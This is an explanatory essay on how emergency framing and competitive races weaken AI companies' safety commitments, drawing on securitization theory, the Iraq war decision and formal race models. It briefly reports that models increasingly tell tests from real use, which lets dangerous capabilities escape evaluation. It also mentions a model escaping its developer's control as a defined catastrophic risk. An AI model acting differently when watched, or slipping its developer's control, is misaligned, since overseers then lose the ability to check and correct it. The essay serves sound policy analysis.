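# How emergency framing suspends AI safety commitments

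## AI safety commitments and the ways they are suspended

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or a government to test, limit, delay or disclose something about an AI system for the sake of safety. Leading AI companies have made many such promises since 2023, most of them voluntary, and have weakened several. Their leaders often spoke at the time about a race against rivals, a threat to survival or an opportunity about to pass. This is emergency framing, which presents a situation as so grave or urgent that ordinary rules may be set aside. It is an open question whether this framing causes commitments to fail or only accompanies competition that would have made them fail anyway.

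Most of the promises come from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of a pledge by sixteen organisations, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the threshold rises as models improve. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

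The same law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

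The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies twice a year, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance.

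### Four kinds of commitment

**Company frameworks.** A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By December 2025, the evaluation group METR had compared twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most centre on an if-then promise: if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, the developer will wait until certain protections are in place. OpenAI's framework, for example, rules out deploying a model that reaches its "High" capability level until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

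**Joint pledges to governments.** In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have internal and external testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated content, publish reports on capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than anything then on the market. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

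Sixteen firms, including Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati ones as well as American, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Each undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No other joint pledge of the period reads so much like a promise to stop. But the document also allows each organisation's approach to "evolve in the future", as long as the organisation explains the change publicly.

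Governments still favour such pledges. In September 2026, six American developers signed a new one at the White House that centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, several developers accepted ten principles that a British foundation had drafted (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

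**Limits on use.** A developer may also promise that customers will not use its models for certain purposes. Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons are the clearest case, because the company lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. Such limits apply only to the uses they specify. The Future of Life Institute reports that a journalist later pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

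**Public review procedures** require testing or reporting at a fixed point, usually before release. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. This is a legal duty, so the state can enforce it instead of relying on the company's word. But the developer may publish the report on the day of release without anyone's approval.

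### Inside an if-then promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The example addresses the fear that a model could act as an expert adviser on weapons, allowing many more people to build them. The commitment has four parts: a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard and a consequence.

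The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Every such definition needs a baseline. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, the release of a rival's newer model cannot make OpenAI's own look harmless. If a developer compared its model only with what was currently on the market, its threshold would rise as those products improved.

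The ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire would give people without relevant expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that lacked the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless organism or, far more often, written questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably well short of the tripwire, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it, because answering questions about biology is not the same as guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. Easy tests therefore work well while models are weak but become ambiguous once models are capable enough for the result to matter, as happened at several companies in 2025. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more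 likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. A careful developer leaves a margin for error and acts when a model seems close to the tripwire.

In Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both safeguards are needed because anyone who has the weights can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Someone has to judge what "reliably" means, and in a voluntary scheme that person usually works for the developer.

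The developer promises not to deploy or even store the model if its safeguards are not ready, which in practice means pausing further development once warning signs appear. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

Karnofsky counts it as a strength of the design that people can sign even if they disagree about when, or whether, dangerous capabilities will arrive. Those who expect them soon get protections soon, and those who doubt they will ever arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. The same feature has a drawback that he does not dwell on. A company gives up little when it makes the promise, and the burden comes later and all at once, when the company has a valuable model, the safeguards are late and competitors may be about to release something similar.

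### How a commitment stops binding

People often say that a company has "abandoned" a safety commitment, which can mean five different things: the company broke the commitment, waived it under its own terms, rewrote it, or let it lapse, or a state overrode it.

A company breaks a commitment when the terms still apply and it does not meet them. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, so it was due to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 2026, found that it had not published one. METR counted twenty companies that had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025 and twelve companies that had published frameworks, so at least eight signatories had not published one. A missed deadline like this is easy to judge, and a company can miss one without making any public argument.

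Most alleged breaches are harder to establish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on 30 indicators drawn from the 2023 pledges. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent on the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers had not found sufficient public documentation. The companies had never promised to publish most of what the researchers looked for, so some may have kept their pledges in private. A firmer finding is that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the pledges.

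A company waives a commitment when it uses an exception written into the commitment's text. Some frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the developer lower its safeguards, or judge its risks differently, because of what rivals do. Executive discretion can also provide an exception. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the company's risk assessments. A company that uses such an exception has technically kept its promise, so any criticism should address how the commitment was drafted and any publicity that made it sound unconditional.

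A company can suspend a commitment by rewriting it. Until Anthropic revised its RSP in February 2026, the policy included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were missing. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also dropped earlier bans on military applications. Revising a commitment is not wrong in itself. The science of testing is young, changes are expected under the Seoul text, and SB 53 permits them if a large developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the timing and reason matter, because replacing a poor test with a better one is quite different from removing a threshold as the company's next model approaches it.

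A commitment can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The White House pledges of 2023 were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the document doesn't specify who determines when that has happened. A company could argue that SB 53, a state law on catastrophic risk, has already released it from the pledges, and a critic could reply that the law doesn't cover watermarks. The administration that collected the pledges has since left office. Its successor rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody rescinded the companies' commitments. These remain on paper without a government sponsor. Blame for a lapse is spread thinly among companies that stopped mentioning a promise and officials who stopped asking about it.

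In an override, a state makes the decision instead of the developer. The Pentagon tried to override Anthropic's limits on use but failed in that instance, because the company gave up the contract and kept the limits. A state can also push a developer towards caution. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with more safeguards than Mythos, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. When a developer obeys an order like this, the questions to ask are whether the government had the legal power to issue it, whether the danger justified it, and whether anyone could review the decision.

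### Framing or competition

These distinctions also help show where emergency framing could have an effect. A company can miss a deadline or let a pledge fade without saying anything, so framing may play no part. A waiver under a competitor clause depends on a condition the company set in advance, so alarming speeches at the time of the waiver can hardly explain it, although similar speeches may have shaped the clause. When a company rewrites a commitment, it has to give reasons that somebody will accept, and emergency framing could supply them. In an override, the framing may have legal force, because a claim about national security can give officials the power to act.

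Rivalry and talk of rivalry usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one leads companies to suspend their commitments. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them with conditions that depend on competitors. Leaders may have persuaded boards, employees, officials and the public that the moment was exceptional, and so weakened or dropped pledges that would otherwise have held. Or each company may have been bound to drop its pledge whatever its leaders said, because it stood to lose customers, investors and influence if it stopped while others continued. A statement that "our competitors will not wait" is evidence for both explanations, because it describes the market and is also a request for an exemption.

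Grave language is not always used to loosen safety commitments. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms.

The two explanations imply different ways to protect a safety commitment. If emergency framing leads companies to suspend commitments, then requiring leaders to prove the emergency to someone independent could save a commitment. If competition is the cause, what leaders say matters little, and a commitment will hold only when it also binds their rivals.

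## Securitization theory and a test for emergency framing

Scholars of international relations have long studied how leaders use talk of threats to free themselves from ordinary rules. The best-known account is securitization theory, which the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver and his colleagues in Copenhagen began to develop in the late 1980s. In securitization, people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, which allows leaders to handle it by exceptional means. If emergency framing suspends AI safety commitments, it probably does so in a similar way, and the theory breaks the process into steps that researchers can look for.

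### From a claim to a broken rule

During the 1980s many scholars wanted to extend the idea of security from armies to the environment, welfare and migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that they assumed security exists independently of what anyone says about it and that more of it is better. He asked instead what a leader does by calling something a security problem.

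Wæver's answer draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances are actions. A person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. In the same way, Wæver argues, when a state's representative invokes security, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block some development. Leaders can make this claim whether their warning is accurate or false.

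A claim about survival can override a rule because it puts one issue ahead of all the others. If a state is about to lose its independence, every other question may soon be irrelevant. Wæver took this pattern from war, in which each side has to commit everything it has or risk losing the power to decide anything afterwards.

With Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, he turned the idea into a method for comparing cases in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the book's terms with quotations from it. First, a speaker, usually a minister or someone else whose position gives the claim weight, points to a referent object, which is something with a recognised right to survive. This is often the state, but it may be an economy, a nation, a religious community or an animal species. The speaker then claims that something threatens its existence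 and demands extraordinary measures, actions that break or bypass the rules that would otherwise apply.

So far this is only a securitizing move, or an attempt at securitization. It succeeds if the audience, the people whose acceptance the speaker needs, agrees that the threat is existential and the measures are necessary. E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes the book's phrase for what the audience endorses, "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind". Buzan and his co-authors did not require that anyone take the measures, only that the claim win enough support to make them legitimate. Explaining why a particular commitment failed requires a stricter standard, because a company's board could accept that there is an emergency and still leave the commitment in place.

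The book also distinguishes a securitized issue from a politicized one. Governments debate, fund and regulate a politicized issue through their usual procedures, and opponents can contest their decisions. A securitized issue has moved outside those procedures. The difference does not depend on the amount of harm at stake. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks, yet governments handle road deaths through ordinary policy and have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. An AI executive who tells legislators that strict testing will cost the country jobs is taking part in ordinary politics. The same executive makes a securitizing move by saying that testing must stop because a hostile state will otherwise dominate the world within two years.

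Stritzel (2007) examines three "facilitating conditions" from the original theory, which make a move more likely to succeed. The first is that the claim follows a familiar pattern, which an introduction from E-International Relations describes as an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. The way out matters as much as the danger, since an audience that thinks nothing can help has no reason to suspend a rule. The second is that the speaker holds a position of authority, and the third is that people already associate the alleged threat with danger, as they do with tanks at a border. Stritzel finds the scheme vague and some of its parts in tension with one another. Even so, it shows that talk of a closing window is so useful to a speaker because it supplies the point of no return.

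Wæver compares invoking security to raising a bet, because the speaker risks their general authority on a single issue. For decades, the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe had presented unwanted change as a threat to the system's survival and suppressed it on those grounds. This stopped working in 1989. Wæver attributes the failure to the ruling elites, where nobody was still willing to issue the call to order that had ended earlier crises. Some governments avoid the bet. Wæver's example is Finland, which was careful not to describe Soviet pressure as a threat to its sovereignty when it could do nothing about it.

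### Britain's decision to invade Iraq

A leader who claims there is an emergency usually addresses several audiences at once, which may disagree. *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (Roe, 2008) uses the British government's decision to join the American invasion of Iraq to work out what each audience contributes.

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier stating that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and was producing more. It recalled Parliament the same day for an emergency session, where Prime Minister Tony Blair presented the dossier. Herring and Robinson (2014) recount these events and add that no such weapons turned up after the invasion, and that people have argued ever since over whether the government was mistaken or deceitful.

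On 18 March 2003, Blair asked the House of Commons to approve the Iraq war. In a speech republished by LabourList as *This is a tough choice, but it is also a stark one* (2016), he told MPs that they could stand British troops down and turn back, or hold firm to the course already set. Reducing the options to two is a common technique. Wæver describes advocates of European integration doing the same when they presented fragmentation as the only alternative. The motion to use "all means necessary" to disarm Iraq passed by 412 votes to 149. Blair's own party was divided, with 254 Labour MPs in favour, 84 against and 69 abstaining, according to PoliticsHome's *Iraq war still haunts Labour MPs*.

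Roe concludes that the public could give Blair "moral" support by agreeing that Iraq was a security problem, while Parliament could give "formal" support by authorising extraordinary measures to deal with it. He considers formal support the more crucial of the two. Based on this distinction, he divides securitization into a stage of identification, in which people come to see an issue as a threat, and a stage of mobilization, in which someone with the authority to approve the response does so.

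Whether Blair had the public's moral support is less clear. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016), summarise Roe's case as one in which Blair lacked it but still obtained Parliament's agreement. Strong (2012) describes a march of more than a million people, polls showing majority opposition, and a leader who overruled both the public and much of his party. But according to LSE's *British political identity and Iraq*, polls before the invasion consistently found that most people thought Iraq was a threat to the UK. The British Foreign Policy Group's *Public Attitudes to UK Military Interventionism* (2020) reports that support for the war averaged 54 percent in YouGov polls between March and December 2003.

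These findings are compatible, because the polls asked about different things at different times. Before the war, most people agreed that Iraq was dangerous but not that the danger justified an invasion. Much of the majority support came after the fighting had begun, so it cannot have helped Blair send troops. A researcher who counted only the marchers would call the securitizing move a failure, and one who relied on the later polls would overestimate support for the war before it began.

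Germany was also an American ally, but its chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, did not present Iraq as a threat that required war. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize*, a paper given at a British International Studies Association conference in 2024, attributes the two countries' different paths to Blair's and Schröder's individual choices. The comparison is some evidence that pressure from an ally does not dictate what a leader says. But it involves only two countries, and they differed in many other ways, including how willing their voters were to send troops abroad.

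Blair won the vote but lost credibility with the public. *Public Opinion, Legitimacy and Tony Blair's War in Iraq* (Strong, 2017) reports that in Labour's own polling after the 2005 election, 60 percent of voters thought the government had lied to the people and Parliament about its reasons for going to war. A leader can persuade the audience whose approval is needed at the time and still leave successors with much less credibility when they give the next warning.

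### Who has to agree, and how anyone can tell

The Belgian political scientist Thierry Balzacq made the most influential criticism of the original theory, that it says too little about audiences and context. In his view, speakers securitize an issue by drawing on metaphors, analogies, stereotypes and emotions that already mean something to a particular audience, not just by using the right words. The same speech may therefore fail with an audience that has different fears.

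If so, researchers need a way to tell when an audience has accepted a claim, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka find that the 1998 book hardly provides one. It requires only that the claim resonate enough to make extraordinary measures possible. Some researchers have used policy change as a convenient sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, and the reasoning can become circular. If the only evidence that a board accepted the emergency claim is that it dropped a commitment, its acceptance can't also explain that decision. The evidence of acceptance has to come from somewhere else, such as a recorded vote, minutes or testimony.

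Another problem is that a claim can have several audiences. Mark Salter, another of the scholars whom Balzacq and his co-authors review, separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations about what makes a claim convincing. A warning that persuades the public may therefore fail to persuade engineers. Balzacq and his co-authors suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one that ultimately gives the speaker or some other authority the power to act. *Social Securitization Theory*, a dissertation that draws on 32 empirical studies, similarly gives a central role to the outside audiences that authorise and legitimise security policy. The dissertation's approach suits public institutions, where it is often clear who has to approve what. In a private company, that information may be in documents that nobody outside has seen.

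Vuori and Rita Floyd do not want to move the theory in this direction. Vuori defends Wæver's original reading, in which securitization resembles a promise because what matters is the act a person performs by speaking, under conventions that speaker and listeners share, rather than the effects that follow. Floyd rejects the requirements that an audience approve and that the threat be existential. Her objection to requiring an audience's approval has some force when a leader can act alone. A chief executive who can change a safety policy by signing a document may give speeches about an emergency without needing to persuade anybody.

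Vuori's defence keeps the theory consistent, but the theory is weak at explaining effects, such as whether emergency framing leads companies to suspend their commitments. A contributor to the Duck of Minerva, an academic blog on world politics, argues that it describes a process without giving a full causal account or properly considering what happens when opponents answer back. Another contributor, in the blog's *Securitization Forum*, asks whether scholars need a separate theory, given how closely securitization resembles the more general idea of framing. The steps can still be useful, but a researcher who finds them all in the right order has only shown that the case fits the theory, and still has to rule out other reasons why the rule gave way.

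### Changes that nobody announces

The Copenhagen scholars described a dramatic break with normal politics. The rival Paris School, whose leading figures include Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, studies how police forces, border agencies and the makers of surveillance systems produce a sense of danger through their routine work. Croft calls this approach "insecuritization theory" and counts it among the most prominent in European security studies. For example, an official can add a category of traveller to a database of suspects without making a speech or suspending a law, and the addition may change how the state treats thousands of people.

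Defenders of the original theory can reply that words and routines depend on each other. Wæver himself noted that invoking security takes more than saying the word, since a government also needs the means to block whatever it calls a threat. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka go further and argue for studying how a claim of danger wins acceptance together with how the practices that embody it arise and change. They also warn against treating the "schools" as strictly separate, because researchers borrow freely from each.

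The Paris School's point applies to safety commitments. A company could shorten its testing period a little with each release until the tests no longer revealed much. No one would have declared an emergency, so a researcher who searched only speeches would find nothing. That researcher would also miss people who are unable to speak. Critical Legal Thinking cites Lene Hansen, a political scientist at Copenhagen, who criticised securitization theory for focusing on the speech of powerful actors, which can hide the insecurity of those for whom speaking up is itself dangerous. Employees who fear dismissal may be in a similar position, and their silence is poor evidence that they accepted a leader's claim.

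### Whether an emergency claim can be justified

Wæver generally prefers desecuritization, which means returning an issue to ordinary debate and procedure. His slogan was "less security, more politics". His example was détente in Cold War Europe. Western governments tried to make Eastern rulers feel less threatened, so the rulers would have fewer excuses to treat contact with the West as a danger to the state. The West German chancellor Willy Brandt explained this as stabilising the status quo in order to overcome it. Wæver grants that détente did not directly cause the changes of 1989, but thinks it softened the regimes enough to make those changes possible.

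Wæver applied the same preference to the environment, which many people wanted to treat as an emergency. Calling an issue a security matter draws attention to it, but also encourages centralised state action, us-against-them thinking and a tendency to look abroad for the cause. None of these suits pollution, which is mostly unintentional and often has domestic sources. Like Buzan, Wæver saw more promise in making producers and consumers count environmental costs in their everyday decisions. Critics reply that climate change is now so serious that only a securitizing move could mobilise enough resources. Wæver did not rule out such moves entirely, and conceded that securitization may sometimes seem necessary to prevent war or dangerous rivalry.

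A harsher critic, Claudia Aradau, considers securitization inherently harmful because it makes fast-track decisions routine and turns some people into enemies. Roe's *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?* (2012) separates her objection to the process from her objection to the outcome. The distinction is useful because a decision can be fast and still open to challenge. MPs debated the Iraq motion for most of a day and could have rejected it. A government can also take extraordinary measures without treating anyone as an enemy, as when it closes schools during an epidemic.

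Floyd has tried to say when securitization is right, using ideas from the ethics of war. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024) she starts from the conditions that make it permissible. There must be a just cause, meaning a real threat to something worth protecting, and the actor must intend to address that threat. The harm the measures do must be proportionate to the harm they prevent. Securitization must also have a better chance of success than the less harmful alternatives, judged on the evidence available beforehand.

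In Floyd's view, securitization becomes obligatory only as a last resort, when the actor has tried plausible and less harmful options at least once and they have failed. She makes an exception for cases in which trying them would be absurd. For example, a government under attack by ballistic missiles need not attempt diplomacy before shooting them down. Floyd rejects the objection that an actor must be obliged to securitize immediately if that is the best option, because she thinks a forecast is too uncertain to remove the actor's freedom to choose how to respond. Trying the alternatives produces better evidence and may also reduce the threat enough to make extraordinary measures unnecessary.

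Unlike Wæver's theory, Floyd's depends on whether the danger is real. Wæver could study how leaders invoke security without deciding whether they were right, but Floyd needs evidence independent of the leader's beliefs. Applied to a safety commitment, her distinction means that a company that says it may set the commitment aside has to show that doing so is likely to work better than milder options. If the company says it has no choice, it should be able to name the milder options it has tried and show how they failed.

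### Threats to something larger than a state

In 1995 Wæver insisted that the concept of security referred to the state. He thought "individual security" and "international security" had no settled meaning of their own. Even the security of a society raised the problem of who could speak for it, since no institution represents a society the way a government represents a state.

Buzan and Wæver loosened this position in *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations* (2009). A macrosecuritization has a referent object larger than a state, such as a civilisation, the international order or humanity as a whole, and it gathers many smaller conflicts under one threat. The Cold War is the classic case. Leaders on each side said they were defending a way of life for all humanity, and governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America could present local rebellions as fronts in the same struggle. Buzan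 and Wæver distinguish several kinds of macrosecuritization by what the speaker claims to defend. Some speakers defend an ideology they consider right for everyone, while others warn of a physical danger to the whole planet, such as nuclear war or climate change.

A macrosecuritization can justify a great deal, because few interests seem to outweigh the survival of humanity, but it is hard to complete. Humanity has no parliament, so no single body can give the formal support that Roe found important in Britain. The speaker has to persuade many governments and organisations, each with its own interests. A physical danger to everyone may also lack an enemy, and Wæver had argued that the field of security developed around conflicts between opposing wills. A speaker can supply one by naming a rival and presenting its victory as the real catastrophe.

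This allows incompatible claims about the same technology, as studies of writing about AI have begun to show. If advanced AI threatens humanity, the extraordinary measure might be to stop building it, whatever companies lose. If the threat is that a rival state will have it first, the measure might be to build faster, and a promise to pause becomes part of the danger. A speaker can switch between these claims in a single speech.

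### Five questions about a suspended commitment

Securitization theory needs some adjustment to fit AI developers. In the original cases, a leader asked to be released from rules that bound the state, whereas a company often wants to be released from a promise it made voluntarily. The same few people at the company may also claim there is an emergency, accept the claim and act on it. Five questions take account of these differences. Did someone invoke an emergency? Did they name the commitment as an obstacle? Did they persuade the people who had to agree? Was the usual procedure then set aside? Is every other explanation insufficient? If the answer to all five is yes, the evidence that emergency framing suspended the commitment is strong.

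1. Did the speaker invoke a threat to survival or a closing window? General talk about staying competitive does not count, and neither does a warning that a product will be late. The speaker should identify what is in danger and suggest that delay would make the harm irreversible. It is worth recording whether the thing in danger is humanity, a country or only the company, since these claims appeal to different audiences.

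2. Did the speaker name the commitment as an obstacle? An executive may talk about a race for years without linking it to any particular rule. The link is clearest when the speaker says that a test, a delay or a limit on use would let the danger happen. In 2003 the British government made a link of this kind when it argued against giving United Nations weapons inspectors more time in Iraq. Without one, a frightening speech and a weakened policy may have nothing to do with each other, even if they appear in the same month.

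3. Who had to accept the claim, and did they? Depending on the commitment, the enabling audience may be a board, a minister, a legislature or a court. Applause from anyone else is at most moral support. A vote or an internal memo is better evidence than the outcome itself, and a refusal is informative too, because it shows that the move failed. Where one executive could change the policy alone, nobody had to accept anything, and the speeches need some other explanation, such as a wish to protect the company's reputation.

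4. Did anyone skip the usual procedure? The answer depends on which procedure one has in mind. A British prime minister could traditionally send troops to war without asking Parliament. Strong's book describes how Blair felt forced to give MPs a vote, which set a precedent for later governments. At home, then, he followed more procedure than the constitution required. Abroad, his government went to war after failing to get the second Security Council resolution it had sought. A company may similarly follow its own amendment process to the letter while removing the substance of a promise. That is a rewrite, and the emergency claim then shows up in the reasons given for it, not in a missing step.

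5. Would cost, new evidence or commercial interest explain the change as well? This is the hardest question, because it asks what would have happened if nobody had spoken of an emergency. It helps to look at rivals that faced the same market and kept their commitments, at whether a policy changed just before it would have become expensive, and at what leaders wrote in private. What they say later can help as well. In 2009 Blair said that he would still have thought it right to remove Saddam Hussein without the weapons, but would have had to use "different arguments", as Holland recounts in *Blair's ‘War on Terror’*. The threat was apparently not what made him want the war, though it may well have been what won him the votes. The leaders of an AI company could likewise want to drop a commitment for commercial reasons and still need talk of an emergency to bring a board or a government along.

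## Race models and how rivalry alone can weaken safety

Securitization theory explains more about how a leader gets permission to break a rule than about why the leader wants to break it. For AI developers, an obvious reason is that a company that spends time on safety may lose to one that doesn't. Economists and philosophers have modeled this competition mathematically, and in many of their models safety declines without anyone declaring an emergency.

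### The basic model

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

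Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can draw level by choosing s − Δ, and can win by going very slightly lower. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore prefers to overtake when

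s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety at or below Δ/e. If its lead, Δ, is larger than e, it can take every precaution and still win. Its safety is therefore min(1, Δ/e), the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, if the leader chose total safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.7, which is better for it than the 0.5 it would get by conceding. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.6, where overtaking and conceding are both worth 0.3 to the follower. The risk of disaster is then 40 percent. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent, although the technology and the lead are unchanged.

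Emergency framing could work this way. A speaker who convinces a government that a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction has raised e to 1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sums up such appeals as "win the race or lose everything". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

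But under the same formula, even a little enmity can greatly reduce safety when the teams are close. If they are level, Δ is zero, and so is the leader's safety at any enmity above zero. With a lead of 0.05, an enmity of only 0.1 cuts safety to one half. An ordinary commercial desire to win could account for that much enmity.

Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering enmity through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects, but do not study what raises it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, say enmity can come from an existing rivalry between states or from a technology that gives the winner so much power that losing is dangerous. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Racing to build a next-generation fighter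 jet would not justify the same risks, even against a bitter enemy. A speaker could therefore raise enmity by making the rival seem more hostile or the technology seem more powerful.

### The number of teams and what they know

The worked example assumes a known lead. To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. The table shows their formulas' results for a few cases, depending on what the teams know about capability.

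| Teams | µ | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

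In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, so the paper describes information as a hazard. A team has a reason to take more risk if it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close. The abstract states that danger grows as teams learn more about each other, but the third row is an exception. When enmity is moderate, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

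Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the result also depends on luck. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. In theirs, the probability of winning rises with a team's score, at a rate they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is very high, their formula for the leader's safety becomes the same Δ/e. When it is lower, a small gain in speed raises the chance of winning only slightly, so fewer teams think it is worth the danger. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less hard.

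Framing can also affect safety by changing beliefs about decisiveness. Emery-Xu and his co-authors warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise risk needlessly. A speaker who insists that the next few months will settle everything may have this effect without mentioning an enemy.

The paper's example of a race based on false beliefs is the contest over intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. The episode fits the model's prediction that a state which believes it is behind will take more risks. It would also fit an account in which alarm caused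 the risk-taking. The paper chose its cases to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

### Companies that race without an enemy

Companies can end up in the same position without any national rivalry. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. As more firms enter, each shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they can expect to lose more than they gain from reaching AGI.

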